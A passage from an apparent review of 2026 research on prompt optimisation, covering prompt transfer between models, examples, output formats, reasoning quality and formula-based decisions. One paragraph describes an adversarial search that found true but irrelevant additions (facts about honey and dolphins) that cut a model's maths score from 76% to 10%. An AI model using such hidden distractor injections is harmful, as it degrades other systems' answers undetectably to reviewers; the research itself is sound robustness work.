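*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested borrowed prompts on a decision task closer to the contract questions, using 400 cases in which a model decides whether one text supports a statement. Prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by 1.4% on average. Those models kept the same answer as before in 90.4% of cases, so the typical borrowed prompt had little effect.

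Grammar correction produced the worst case. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) wanted models to fix the errors in learners' essays and change nothing else. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 started from one detailed prompt and tuned a version for each of four models. The researchers then ran every version on all four models.

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
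|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50.7 | 55.8 | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| Tuned for Qwen3-8B | 52.3 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| Tuned for GPT-4.1-mini | 42.2 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Tuned for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.5 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.2 |
| Tuned for Gemini 3 Flash | 23.6 | 54.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 |

Each model did best with its own prompt. Claude and Gemini also improved with every borrowed prompt, but Qwen, by far the smallest model, scored lower with all three, and Gemini's prompt cut its score by more than half.

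The score explains how this happened. It is F0.5, a relative of the F1 used for the contracts:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's corrections that were right, and R is the share of the real errors that it corrected. F0.5 gives P more weight, so it penalises unnecessary changes. Gemini had been changing too much, and its tuned prompt limited this by listing things to leave alone and a few permitted punctuation fixes. Its P rose from 56% to 65% while its R fell from 53% to 42%, which raised its F0.5. Qwen was already correcting too little, only 30% of the errors. With Gemini's prompt it corrected 7%, and its P hardly changed.

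Part of Qwen's loss may come from the batch size. The models corrected several sentences at a time, and Qwen leaves more sentences unchanged as the batch grows. It received Gemini's prompt with batches of 15 and the untuned prompt with batches of five. But it scored 42.2 with GPT-4.1-mini's prompt, also in batches of 15, so batch size alone can't explain a fall to 23.6.

*APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of a prompt suit a new model. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, read a busy chat channel and decided which conversation each message continued, or whether the message started a new one. A teacher from the same Qwen family used GEPA's method to revise the instructions, the layout of the chat in the prompt, or both. Changing the layout helped most. The best version averaged 68.7 across seven measures, compared with 57.5 for the best hand-refined prompt.

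The researchers then gave the tuned prompts to Gemma-4-12B, a Google model of similar size. In most set-ups the new layouts did worse than the starting prompt, but the new instructions beat it in every set-up where tuning had changed them. This fits the chess result for Flash Lite, whose prompt consisted mostly of examples and did badly on other models. Instructions may not always be safe to reuse, though, since the grammar prompt that made Qwen do much worse was mostly instructions. Takada and colleagues also tuned each version only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

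### Tuning on a cheap model for a stronger one

Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model, by 9.0 points over six tasks. Tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini directly raised it by 12.2. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) uses this transfer to save money. Almost all the cost of running GEPA comes from the student repeatedly answering test cases, so they used the cheapest available model as the student and a strong one to rewrite the prompt. They then gave the finished prompt to a more expensive model. In 36 of 48 comparisons, the prompt did at least as well as one tuned on the expensive model itself. The search cost 5.6 to 54 times less.

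They also tested which of the two roles matters more, on a task where models follow detailed instructions. The figures are Claude Haiku 4.5's scores with the finished prompts.

| Model that answers during tuning | Haiku rewrites the prompt | Sonnet 5 rewrites the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano (cheapest) | 39.5 | 54.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 56.0 |

Using a stronger model to write the prompt added 15.1 points when the cheapest model answered and 9.0 when Haiku answered. With Sonnet writing the prompt, switching the answering model from the cheapest one to Haiku added only 1.4 points and raised the cost from about $3 to $28.50. This supports having a strong model write the prompt. It also adds to the *PROPEL* results, where a student model with 1 billion parameters did badly when it revised its own prompts.

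Oved and colleagues suggest that a weak model has trouble with anything vague, so prompts written for it must be explicit, which makes them easy for a stronger model to follow. The prompts tuned on cheap models were longer and had more direct commands, but nobody has tested whether that is why they worked. The method also needs a cheap model that gets some answers right. If it scores close to zero under every prompt, the program cannot identify the better prompts.

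The evidence is less encouraging for the usual practice, in which a stronger model writes prompts for a weaker student. A strong model may cope with a prompt that leaves gaps or guards against a mistake it doesn't make. A firm that moves from a small student to a larger one can reasonably start from its old prompt, while one that moves to a smaller student should expect to tune again. Both should test the prompt on the new student, because in the chess study even prompts from weak models didn't reliably help stronger ones.

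### Better at puzzles, no better at chess

The chess researchers also checked whether the tuned prompts helped in actual games. Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen each played 30 short games with the plain prompt and 30 with its best puzzle prompt. Each game started from the normal opening position or one of eight common openings, and the model played at most ten moves against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. After each move, Stockfish calculated how much worse that move was than the best one available, in hundredths of a pawn.

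The average loss per move fell from 56.0 to 52.7 for Flash Lite, from 4,608 to 4,517 for DeepSeek and from 7,094 to 7,030 for Qwen, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The DeepSeek and Qwen averages are so high because a single move that runs into checkmate carries a huge penalty. The teacher, with the plain prompt, lost 17.9 per move on average. There were small signs of improvement in the number of games Stockfish won by checkmate, which fell from 14 to 9 against Qwen and from 9 to 6 against DeepSeek, but 30 games are too few to rule out luck.

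A chess puzzle is an unusual position with one move that wins or saves the game, and the player knows the move is there. Most positions in a real game have several reasonable moves and nothing to find, so advice to look for a forcing move is less useful and may mislead. Tuning a loan office's prompt on disputed cases, because they are the interesting ones, can cause the same problem. The smaller models' scores on those cases may rise while their handling of ordinary applications, which are most of the work, stays the same or gets worse.

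Sometimes a gain carries over to new data. The best chat layout for Qwen3.5-9B also beat the hand-refined prompts on two other collections of chat messages, one on different subjects and one from a different platform. On a second set of essays, tuning the grammar prompts raised Qwen3-8B's score from 55.0 to 59.8 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 60.9 to 64.9, but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by about half a point each.

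### A teacher that never tests its prompt

When someone asks a strong model for a better prompt and uses it without testing it, the prompt is only a guess at what the student model needs. The optimisers in the chess study also generated guesses, but most could discard bad ones. In 21 of the 141 tuning runs, the program kept the original prompt because nothing it had tried was better. In those runs, a teacher that writes only one prompt would have produced one of the rejected prompts or something similar.

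Testing a prompt on the teacher, or on whichever model is convenient, is a weak substitute for testing it on the model that will use it. Gemini's grammar prompt raised Claude's score slightly, so a firm that had tested it only on Claude would have had no warning before giving it to Qwen. Reading the prompt isn't enough either. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for additions that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task or removing anything it needed. The resulting prompt mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open, and GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%. No teacher would write such a prompt by accident, but every instruction in it was correct, so a reviewer checking for mistakes would have found none.

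A small test is enough to prevent the worst outcomes. If a new prompt cuts accuracy from 70% to 40%, a sample of 50 labelled cases would show about 20 right answers instead of 35. The test can also be cheap, as the whole chess study cost about $800, or roughly $5 for each tuning run or baseline test. The firm should repeat the test when it replaces the student model, since the old prompt may be correcting faults that the new model doesn't have.

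## Example outputs and required formats: what they teach and what they cost

Flash Lite's best chess prompt consisted mostly of solved positions, and it is unknown what the model learned from them. An example output can show which answers are allowed, how to format them, how much explanation to give, and the rule that links a case to its answer. A student model can learn the first three without learning the rule.

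Suppose a shop refunds goods that come back within 30 days and unopened. Its prompt states that rule and gives one example output:

> Kettle, returned after 12 days, unopened. Decision: refund. Reason: within 30 days.

The next customer returns headphones after 12 days, with the box opened. A student that copies the example will write "Decision: refund. Reason: within 30 days." The shop's software can read this because the answer is allowed and the format is correct, but the decision is wrong. The student has also copied the sample's length. Its three-word reason covers only the time limit, while this case depends on whether the box was opened. A sample that went through both conditions would at least make the student write something about the box.

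Example outputs may teach the rule less than people assume. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) separately tested the effects of correct answers, the kind of text in the sample cases, the set of labels, and the pairing of cases with labels. It found that correct answers contributed little of the gain from including examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested examples with worked-out reasoning on mathematics and found that they mainly help strong models produce the expected format. Weaker models may still learn something from the reasoning.

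### Copying the nearest example

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test in which copying an example and applying the rule lead to different answers. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words. In one, "big" adds -or, "small" adds -il, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and then asks for "big many wug". The rule gives wug-or-nak, but a model that copies the endings from the nearest example answers wug-or-um. The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorised them.

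Six of the 17 models put at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability on the copied answer. Eight put at most 30% on it, and three fell in between. Size didn't explain the split, since a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters copied, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and Gemma-3 with 4 billion applied the rule. A firm therefore has to test its own student, for instance with a case like the headphones, which resembles a sample but gets a different answer under the rule.

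Removing the misleading example weakened the copied answer in these tests, but it may not be enough to produce the right one. When Yang and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty that blocked the route it used for copying, it still never wrote the right word. The model had no correct answer to give in place of the copied one. Models learned to combine the endings from training documents that contained definitions of endings followed by questions about them, but a prompt can't replace that training.

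### How many examples a description is worth

Most teachers' prompts contain both a description of the task and some examples. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure the description in units of examples. Give a model n examples and a description, and record its error. Then take the description away and add examples until the error is the same again. If that takes n* examples in total, the description's effective sample size is

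ESS = n* − n

A value of 10 means that the description is worth ten more examples.

Their main test for language models was guessing a number, because there they could calculate the best possible answer. The numbers in each prompt scatter around a hidden mean with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 60, and each number counts as one example. The description gives an estimate m of the hidden mean, and a standard deviation for that estimate. If this is 10, the description is as precise as (60/10)² = 36 examples, and the best guess is

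(36m + n × ȳ) / (36 + n)

where ȳ is the average of the n examples. With four examples, the description should get 36/40 of the weight, or 90%. Six open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters gave it between 18% and 44% when they answered without reasoning first. They followed four rough examples in preference to a description worth 36.

Three of these models also ran with reasoning on. The table gives the description's worth as measured on the ideal predictor's error curve, because two of the models stop improving after about 32 examples. The error columns are for prompts with four examples.

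| Model | Worth in examples, no reasoning | Worth, with reasoning | Typical error, no reasoning | Typical error, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6 | 35 | 24.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.1 | 34 | 26.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.7 | 24 | 23.7 | 11.0 |
| Best possible | 34.6 | 34.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

The two runs of each model also differed in software and settings, so reasoning may not account for the whole improvement. Reasoning also doesn't always work, since the same description helped Olmo 3 7B Think, which always reasons, only about as much as six examples would.

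Rewording the description changed how much weight the models gave it, but none of the four wordings made them adjust that weight to how precise the description was. When the prompt put the mean at "about" a number, "give or take" the standard deviation, Gemma 4 31B without reasoning relied entirely on the description in a case where the right weight was 20%.

A teacher's description can also be wrong, as parts of the loan rubric were. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how this possibility affects a description's value in a prediction problem with five unknown quantities. If the description certainly applies, making it a hundred times more precise raises its value from 5.9 examples to 106. If there is a 10% chance that it belongs to some other task, the same change raises its value only from 4.1 examples to 4.7, because without examples nothing in the prompt shows whether it applies. Once the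 prompt has 100 examples, the doubtful description is worth another 83.5 examples, so they recommend giving examples alongside any instruction that may be wrong.

This only helps if the model compares the two. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did so almost perfectly with reasoning and hardly at all without it, but the researchers ran this test only on closed models. They also used only closed models in their test closest to a structured decision, in which a model sorts messages into two folders under a written policy note. When Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol could reason and had seen two sorted messages, a specific note helped them about as much as ten more sorted messages would have, against an ideal of 11.4. It is unknown whether a 9-billion-parameter student could do the same.

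### Cutting an example down

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) measured how much of an example a model needs. The prompt asked the model to turn two successive versions of a programming request into numbered requirements and logical formulas, and it included a worked example. A program cut pieces out of the prompt and kept a cut only if the model's output matched its full-prompt output twice in a row. The cutting therefore stopped when the output changed, not necessarily when accuracy fell, though the researchers had checked the full-prompt outputs against handwritten answers.

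On average, six open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters could do without 65.3% of the 1,749 characters of example text. The two largest could do without 79% and 86%, but Llama 3.1 8B could do without only about half. The amount of text a model needed was only loosely related to its size, since Gemma 2 9B managed with a third and Mistral Small 24B needed more than half. Notes on how one request related to the next were the easiest to remove. The short labels for requests and requirements were the most likely to remain, which fits the idea that an example mostly supplies a layout.

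The researchers then gave each shortened prompt to the other five models. With output randomness set to zero, 22 of the 30 pairings produced usable output, which matched the full-prompt answers 78.1% of the time on average, or about 57% if the eight failures count as zero. Gemma 2 9B's prompt, at around 90 tokens, averaged 96.7% on the other models. Llama 3.3 70B's 29-token prompt did about half as well, and Qwen 2.5 32B's prompt worked on none of the others. A firm should therefore trim a prompt on the student that will use it, not on a stronger model.

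Alfageeh and colleagues trimmed and tested the prompts on the same two inputs, so we don't know how the shortened prompts would do on others. An office could run a better test with a few dozen held-out cases.

### What a required format costs

If examples mainly teach layout, it matters whether that layout hurts performance. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate science questions, logic puzzles and writing. The models answered in free text, in Markdown, in the typesetting language LaTeX, and in JSON and XML, which put each part of an answer in a named field. On every task except writing, a right answer counted even when its layout was broken, so the scores measure reasoning rather than formatting.

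All six open-weight models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, did worse on average when the prompt asked for a specific format. Qwen3-8B fell 6.6 points from its free-text score of 62.5%, while Olmo 3.1 32B fell only 0.9. Asking for LaTeX cut Qwen3-8B's writing score from 51.5 to 37.8, and removing the markup before judging raised it only to 41.4. Of the four closed models, only the oldest, GPT-5 nano, lost accuracy on the reasoning tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained one to three points.

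A format can even help a model that would otherwise guess. Olmo 3.1 32B answered 16% of the logic puzzles with hardly any reasoning when it responded in free text. A template with a reasoning field prevented this.

### Where the loss comes from

Software can enforce a format through the decoder, the program that picks each next token from the model's probabilities, by blocking every token that would break the format. Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without this blocking. On average, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6. They found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 the effect was already present without blocking. Many researchers have attributed the lost accuracy to blocking, since it can push a model away from what it would otherwise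 have written.

Requiring JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics score by 9.4 points when the prompt gave a formal definition of the format, 6.4 when it gave examples, and 11.5 when it gave both. No wording solved the problem, probably because every version still asked the model to reason and fill in a structure in the same reply. Formatted replies were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers most often turned wrong where the length changed most. The templates already put the reasoning field before the answer field, as OpenAI's guidance advises, so that order alone doesn't prevent the loss.

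Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the accuracy lost to a required format depends on how close a model is to its limits. Fan tested a JSON template with fields such as the known values, the approach and checked steps, and a control prompt that asked for the same things in ordinary prose. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a short request to think step by step, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with the JSON template. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with all three. On easy school mathematics, no model lost a significant amount of accuracy.

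Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy in Fan's test but not in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Most of the loss in Fan's test probably came from replies that reached the token limit before finishing a long template. Lee and colleagues used templates with two fields and allowed 8,192 tokens. The token limit can't explain every loss, though, because GPT-4o mini lost 28 points on the hard problems even with four times the allowance. It also lost 19 points on ten-option questions in law, physics and philosophy, which are closer to a structured decision. Opus 4.7, one of the strongest closed models, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, although that is a difference of only seven questions out of 133.

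### Readable answers and right answers

A teacher that adds a strict template to a small student's prompt can therefore lower the student's accuracy even while making more of its answers readable. The worst case in *The Format Tax* was GPT-5.4 nano, one of the closed models that did well when nothing enforced the format. With XML enforced, its mathematics score fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It wrote things like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer, in valid XML.

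An answer the software can't read counts as wrong in practice, however good the reasoning behind it. In the same study, the open-weight models produced valid output 55.7% of the time with the prompt alone and 92.2% with blocking, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If validity and correctness were independent, about 32% of the replies would be both valid and correct without blocking, and about 51% with it. A firm that must get the format in a single step should therefore enforce it.

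But free text scored 61.5%, and a firm can keep most of that by splitting the work into two requests. In the first, the student gets the case and the criteria, with no mention of a format, and reasons to an answer. In the second, the firm sends that answer back and asks for it in the required layout, with blocking on if the software needs it. Compared with a single step, this improved accuracy significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a formatted reply raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average but significantly reduced it in 11 combinations. Fan got a similar result within one reply by having the model finish its reasoning before starting the JSON, which recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's.

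Example outputs are useful in the formatting step. When Qwen3-8B had to rewrite its logic answers in LaTeX from a formal definition alone, it scored 36.3 points lower than with free text. When it was given examples instead of the definition, it scored 4.5 points higher than with free text.

The second request adds delay and roughly doubles the number of tokens, which matters on an office machine. It may not be worthwhile for a short checklist that ends in one word, like the ticket prompt. Lee and colleagues chose tasks that need long reasoning, and they expect smaller losses on simpler ones. A firm can measure the loss on its own task by running the same hundred labelled cases with and without the template and counting correct answers separately from readable ones.

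## Better reasoning and better decisions: four studies that tell them apart

A firm that counts correct answers and readable answers separately still hasn't measured the reasoning behind them. That reasoning matters because someone may have to defend a decision to the customer it affects, and because a student model that gets one case right for a bad reason may well get the next one wrong.

### The parts of reasoning quality

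"Better reasoning" can mean at least four things, and a firm can measure each of them separately:

- the reply mentions the relevant factors
- each statement about the case is correct
- the verdict follows from those statements
- the verdict is right

A customer writes in a support ticket, "No rush, but since the update I can see another company's invoices in my account." The data factor is yes and the other three are no, so the rule requires escalation. Here are four invented replies.

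| Reply | Factors mentioned | Correct statements | Verdict follows | Verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: no. Impact: no. Repeat: no. No workaround: no. Do not escalate. | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Yes | No |
| Data: yes. Impact: no. Repeat: no. No workaround: no. Do not escalate. | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | No | No |
| Data: no. Impact: yes. Repeat: yes. No workaround: no. Escalate. | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Yes | Yes |
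| Another company's invoices are visible. Escalate. | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 | Yes | Yes |

The last reply is good, although it mentions only one factor. The others mention all four because the prompt's example output has a slot for each. A student that wrote the same four lines under every ticket would mention just as many. So when a teacher adds a list of factors to a prompt, the student's replies will almost always mention more factors. This is good evidence that the student follows the layout, but not about the other three columns.

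Raters need to keep these parts separate too. In *CoRA* (2026), a judge model checks whether a model's reasons use relevant evidence, follow coherent steps and support the answer it chose. The judge isn't given the correct answer, so it is less able to reward weak reasons just because the verdict was right. In *SciVQR* (2026), GPT-4o marked models' reasoning on science questions against expert solutions, checking for invented steps, missing steps and repetition, among other things. MiMo-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o, but its reasoning was wordier and more repetitive, which lowered its marks. GPT-4o also marked its own reasoning, which may have raised its score.

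### Ratings of reasoning after a prompt rewrite

A direct test of whether a teacher's prompt improves reasoning would have a strong model rewrite an open-weight model's decision prompt, with listed factors and sample outputs, and have people rate the student's reasoning under the original and rewritten prompts. No published study seems to do all of this.

Koralewski's *Reasoning Distillation by Prompt Optimization* (2025) is the closest in aim. It starts from reasoning traces, the working that a "parent" (a larger model or a human expert) writes before an answer. A program then searches for a prompt that brings the student model's reasoning closer to those traces. The abstract describes better logical consistency and step-by-step reasoning, but the result it gives is a smaller gap in benchmark performance, which is evidence about answers. Closeness to the parent is also a form of agreement,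 so a student could get closer by copying the parent's mistakes. *Concept Distillation from Strong to Weak Models via Hypotheses-to-Theories Prompting*, in which a strong model writes rules from a weak model's errors, also reports performance on code and mathematics.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* does compare reasoning after a change of prompt. When two prompts lead to the same answer, its judge model reads both chains of reasoning and picks the better one. On puzzles about who is lying, the judge tended to prefer a prompt that solved every puzzle to one that solved 85.2%, which is encouraging. In one less encouraging comparison, both prompts led to the correct answer, "No". One reply said that since Kristian lies and Sherrie says so, Sherrie tells the truth. The other said that Sherrie's statement that Kristian lies is true. The judge chose the second as more concise and direct, although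 both make the same inference.

A firm could run the missing experiment itself on 50 or 100 held-out cases. The raters should work from a list of factors that the teacher didn't write; otherwise the student will get credit for repeating the teacher's list. They should also see all replies in the same layout, so that they can't tell which prompt produced each one.

People should write the raters' list of criteria if possible. In *RubricBench* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2's score as a judge of other models' answers rose from 38.8% to 57.8% when it worked from criteria it had written. Replacing models' criteria with human ones brought a further gain of about 26% for both small and large judges. A model-written list can still help with answers. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), Qwen3-8B did better on reasoning problems when its prompt included generated rubrics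 as hints.

### Advice drawn from reasoning traces

Many small models can run with reasoning on, which is slow and usually more accurate, or off. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, tried to get some of the benefit of reasoning into a prompt that works with reasoning off. The traces came from the student itself, and larger models only interpreted them:

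1. The student answers practice problems twice, with reasoning off and on. The program keeps the problems where one answer is right and the other wrong.
2. For each of these, GPT-5.4 mini gets both answers, the correct answer and the student's trace. It explains why reasoning helped or hurt and suggests a piece of advice.
3. The larger GPT-5.4 condenses the suggestions into things to do and things to avoid, and writes three candidate prompts.
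4. The student tries all three on validation problems, and the program keeps the best.

One task was to predict whether a short Python program would fail, and with which error. In one example, the program was meant to remove negative numbers from a list, but the list contained a string, which Python can't compare with zero. With the original prompt, the student predicted no error. It predicted the right error when the new prompt instructed it to trace the program on the actual values and check their types at the first operation.

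The students were two Qwen3 and two Gemma 4 models, all small. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems they got right with reasoning off, before and after the prompt change.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program | 39.6 → 41.9 | 42.6 → 45.9 | 52.5 → 56.9 | 63.7 → 68.5 |
| Predict an error | 44.7 → 56.2 | 56.5 → 63.9 | 61.8 → 64.5 | 71.5 → 73.9 |
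| Find an input that fits | 59.6 → 61.6 | 56.9 → 64.8 | 60.8 → 63.5 | 89.0 → 90.5 |
| Predict the output | 72.0 → 71.9 | 74.6 → 75.9 | 81.6 → 83.4 | 89.8 → 89.8 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 16 comparisons, though one gain is too small to show in the table. The mean gain was 3.5 points, and ten gains were statistically significant.

To see whether the traces mattered, Faisal and colleagues repeated the process but gave the teacher only the two answers and whether each was right. The full method did better in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average, though only five of the 16 differences were significant. The benefit of the traces varied widely between tasks and models, and the largest difference was 13 points, for Qwen3-4B on finding an input. Since the full method beat the original prompt by only two points there, the prompt written without traces must have been about 11 points worse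 than the original.

The new prompts shortened the output but didn't replace reasoning. With the new prompt and reasoning off, students wrote 29% to 87% fewer tokens than with the original prompt and reasoning on. The Gemma models lost only 1.3 points of accuracy on average from this change, while the Qwen models lost 16.8. Qwen writes very long traces, so part of that difference may come from how much reasoning each family does. When reasoning was limited to give about the same total output as the new prompt, the new prompt did better in five of six comparisons. Using the new prompt with reasoning on helped in 12 of 16 comparisons, by 1.6 points on average.

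The advice seems to work by getting the student to write out a little of its working. The new prompts produced longer answers than the old ones in 86 of 96 test sets, even with reasoning off. They were only about 56 tokens longer on average, and the added text was mostly general instructions, such as to track each value as the program runs or try a concrete example. This explanation fits the finding that students lost accuracy when a required template cut their working short.

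Longer advice can make a student model reason incorrectly. One problem asks how many words a person could have meant to type if they held a key down too long at most once. For "aaaa" the answer is four: a, aa, aaa and aaaa. The optimiser GEPA had written Qwen3-4B a 918-token prompt that included solutions to three unrelated problems and a recipe for problems with an "at most" condition. Qwen followed the recipe, failed to track whether the one long key press had already happened, and answered five. With the 81-token prompt from the traces, which had instructions to derive the counting rule and test it on a difficult example, it answered four. This is a single example, and the two methods scored the same on average over the 16 comparisons.

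The method also depends on a strong teacher. When one of the small models replaced both GPT models, average accuracy fell by 4.5 to 6.6 points on predicting errors and by 3.8 to 11.4 on finding an input. The average gains on those tasks had been about 6.0 and 3.5 points, so small teachers removed most or all of the benefit. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026), which distils reasoning into reusable written skills, reports that its skills made a Qwen model worse at retail tasks.

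All of these tests checked whether the final answer or program was correct. Nobody rated the students' working or confirmed the teacher's explanations of why reasoning had helped, so an explanation could be wrong and still lead to useful advice. A computer can also check code, which makes it easier to measure how useful advice is than it would be for loan applications.

### Good information, poor choices

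Even correct reasoning doesn't help if the student doesn't act on it. The bank-statement study didn't show whether the student had missed warning signs or had seen them and weighed them more leniently. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) separated these two possibilities in games where some relevant facts are hidden, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

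In the simplest game, two players each choose A or B at the same time. The prompt gives the points for every combination and the choices made so far. The model has to infer the opponent's fixed pattern, such as choosing A 70% of the time. Suppose choosing A earns 2 points against A and 8 against B, while choosing B earns 6 against A and 1 against B. Against this opponent, A earns an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 points and B earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5, so the model should choose B.

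To measure what the model had worked out about the opponent, the researchers asked it directly and also trained a simple formula to predict the opponent's pattern from the model's internal activations. They call the formula's output the model's internal belief. Across the three kinds of game they tested, internal beliefs were more accurate than the model's own statements on four of five measures. A student's written reasons may therefore leave out information the student has picked up, which is another problem with rating reasoning by reading it.

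The models used this information badly. In about 95% of games, the best choice given the model's internal beliefs would have scored higher than its actual play. Llama's play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random choice and the best possible result, and acting on its internal beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the rest. Acting on the models' stated beliefs would also have scored higher than their actual play.

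When researchers tried to fix this by putting the beliefs into the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot, but their earnings didn't rise consistently. Adding the beliefs did reduce a bias towards the letter A. Without them, the models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the better choice, but gave B much less when B was better. Swapping the labels showed that the models preferred the letter itself and not the option listed first, so a firm should avoid labelling its options A and B, or at least test them with the labels swapped.

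A formula may recover information that the model has but never uses, so "belief" is a loose word for what it recovers. The payoff result still holds, because it shows only that enough information for a better choice was available. A larger limit is that the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing any reasoning. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly closed in games with two choices but returned in games with three.

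### Taking the weights out of the prompt

If a model reads a case well but combines the facts badly, something else can do the combining. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, let a language model read the case and a small formula make the decision:

1. The model describes 20 situations that would lead to a given outcome, such as approving a loan, and condenses them into yes-or-no factors. It then checks that each factor favours one outcome and that the list covers the information in the case.
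2. The model gets up to 256 made-up combinations of factors and rates how likely approval is for each, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
3. A program gives each phrase a starting number and fits a weight for each factor. It then adjusts the numbers to suit the weights, refits the weights, and repeats until the results settle.
4. For a real case, the model marks each factor as yes, no or unknown. It fills in the unknown ones 50 times with plausible values, and the program averages the results.

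The formula is

P(approve) = σ(α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ)

Here fⱼ is 1 if factor j holds and 0 if it doesn't, βⱼ is its weight, and γᵢⱼ is an extra effect when factors i and j both hold. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. For loans, the weight was 1.82 for stable employment and 1.67 for an acceptable level of debt, with an extra 0.62 for having both. Suppose an applicant with neither has z = −2, which gives a 12% chance of approval. Leaving other pairs of factors aside, having both raises z to 2.11 and the chance to 89%. Without the extra term, the chance would be 82%.

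A prompt can state weights too, but models don't follow them reliably. He and colleagues told Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to ignore a named factor. The factor's effect on the answer shrank by only 6% to 43%, depending on the model and how they asked. When told to count one factor up to five times as much as another, the models missed the ratio by 63% to 95%. This is a problem for rubrics like the lender's, which told the model not to penalise bounced payments. In the formula, setting a factor's weight to zero removes its effect entirely.

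IDEA's accuracy gains depended on model size. Over five datasets, covering share prices, German loan applicants and everyday reasoning, Qwen3 32B averaged 78.6% with the formula and 73.2% when asked for a probability directly. GPT-5.2 scored 77.9% when it reasoned step by step. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the formula barely helped on average (71.6% against 71.4%), and on loans it did worse, at 53.3% against 56.1%. Even the best loan score, 68.9%, is below the 70% that calling every applicant a good risk would score, since 700 of the 1,000 applicants in the German dataset are good risks.

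In a sample of the small model's wrong answers, 58.4% came from misjudging a factor, compared with 31.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Given the sentence "The executive dismissed the proposal without reviewing the supporting data", the small model marked the decision-maker as having evaluated the proposal thoroughly, apparently because the words "proposal" and "data" were there. No formula can fix such misreadings, so a firm with a very small student model should check how it reads the factors before adjusting the weights.

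The weights also come from the model's own ratings of made-up cases, not from real outcomes. If the model wrongly treats payday loans as a predictor of losses, the formula will reproduce the error. A lender with repayment records could fit the same kind of formula to real outcomes, which would test the weights as well as make them visible.

The model's list of factors can also have gaps. For the German loans, three credit analysts named nine factors and the model named seven, with six in common. The analysts' list included an existing relationship with the bank, the regional economy and the quality of a guarantor, and adding the factors the model had missed raised accuracy by 2.3 points. In another test, experts changed weights or added factors in 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong, and this corrected 38% of them. Giving equivalent advice in words to a model that reasoned step by step corrected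 12%. The test included only wrong answers, so it can't show how many right answers the changes would have made wrong.

Some judgements may be hard to reduce to a list of criteria. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) had models score texts on written criteria and used the scores to predict human choices. For predicting whether a paper was accepted after peer review, the best set of criteria reached an AUC of 0.694, compared with 0.777 for the study's full model of the preferences. For predicting which pieces of creative writing readers upvoted, the gap was 0.14. Optimising the scoring models' prompts raised the AUC by at most 0.05, and only for peer review.

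### Changing the detail that decides the case

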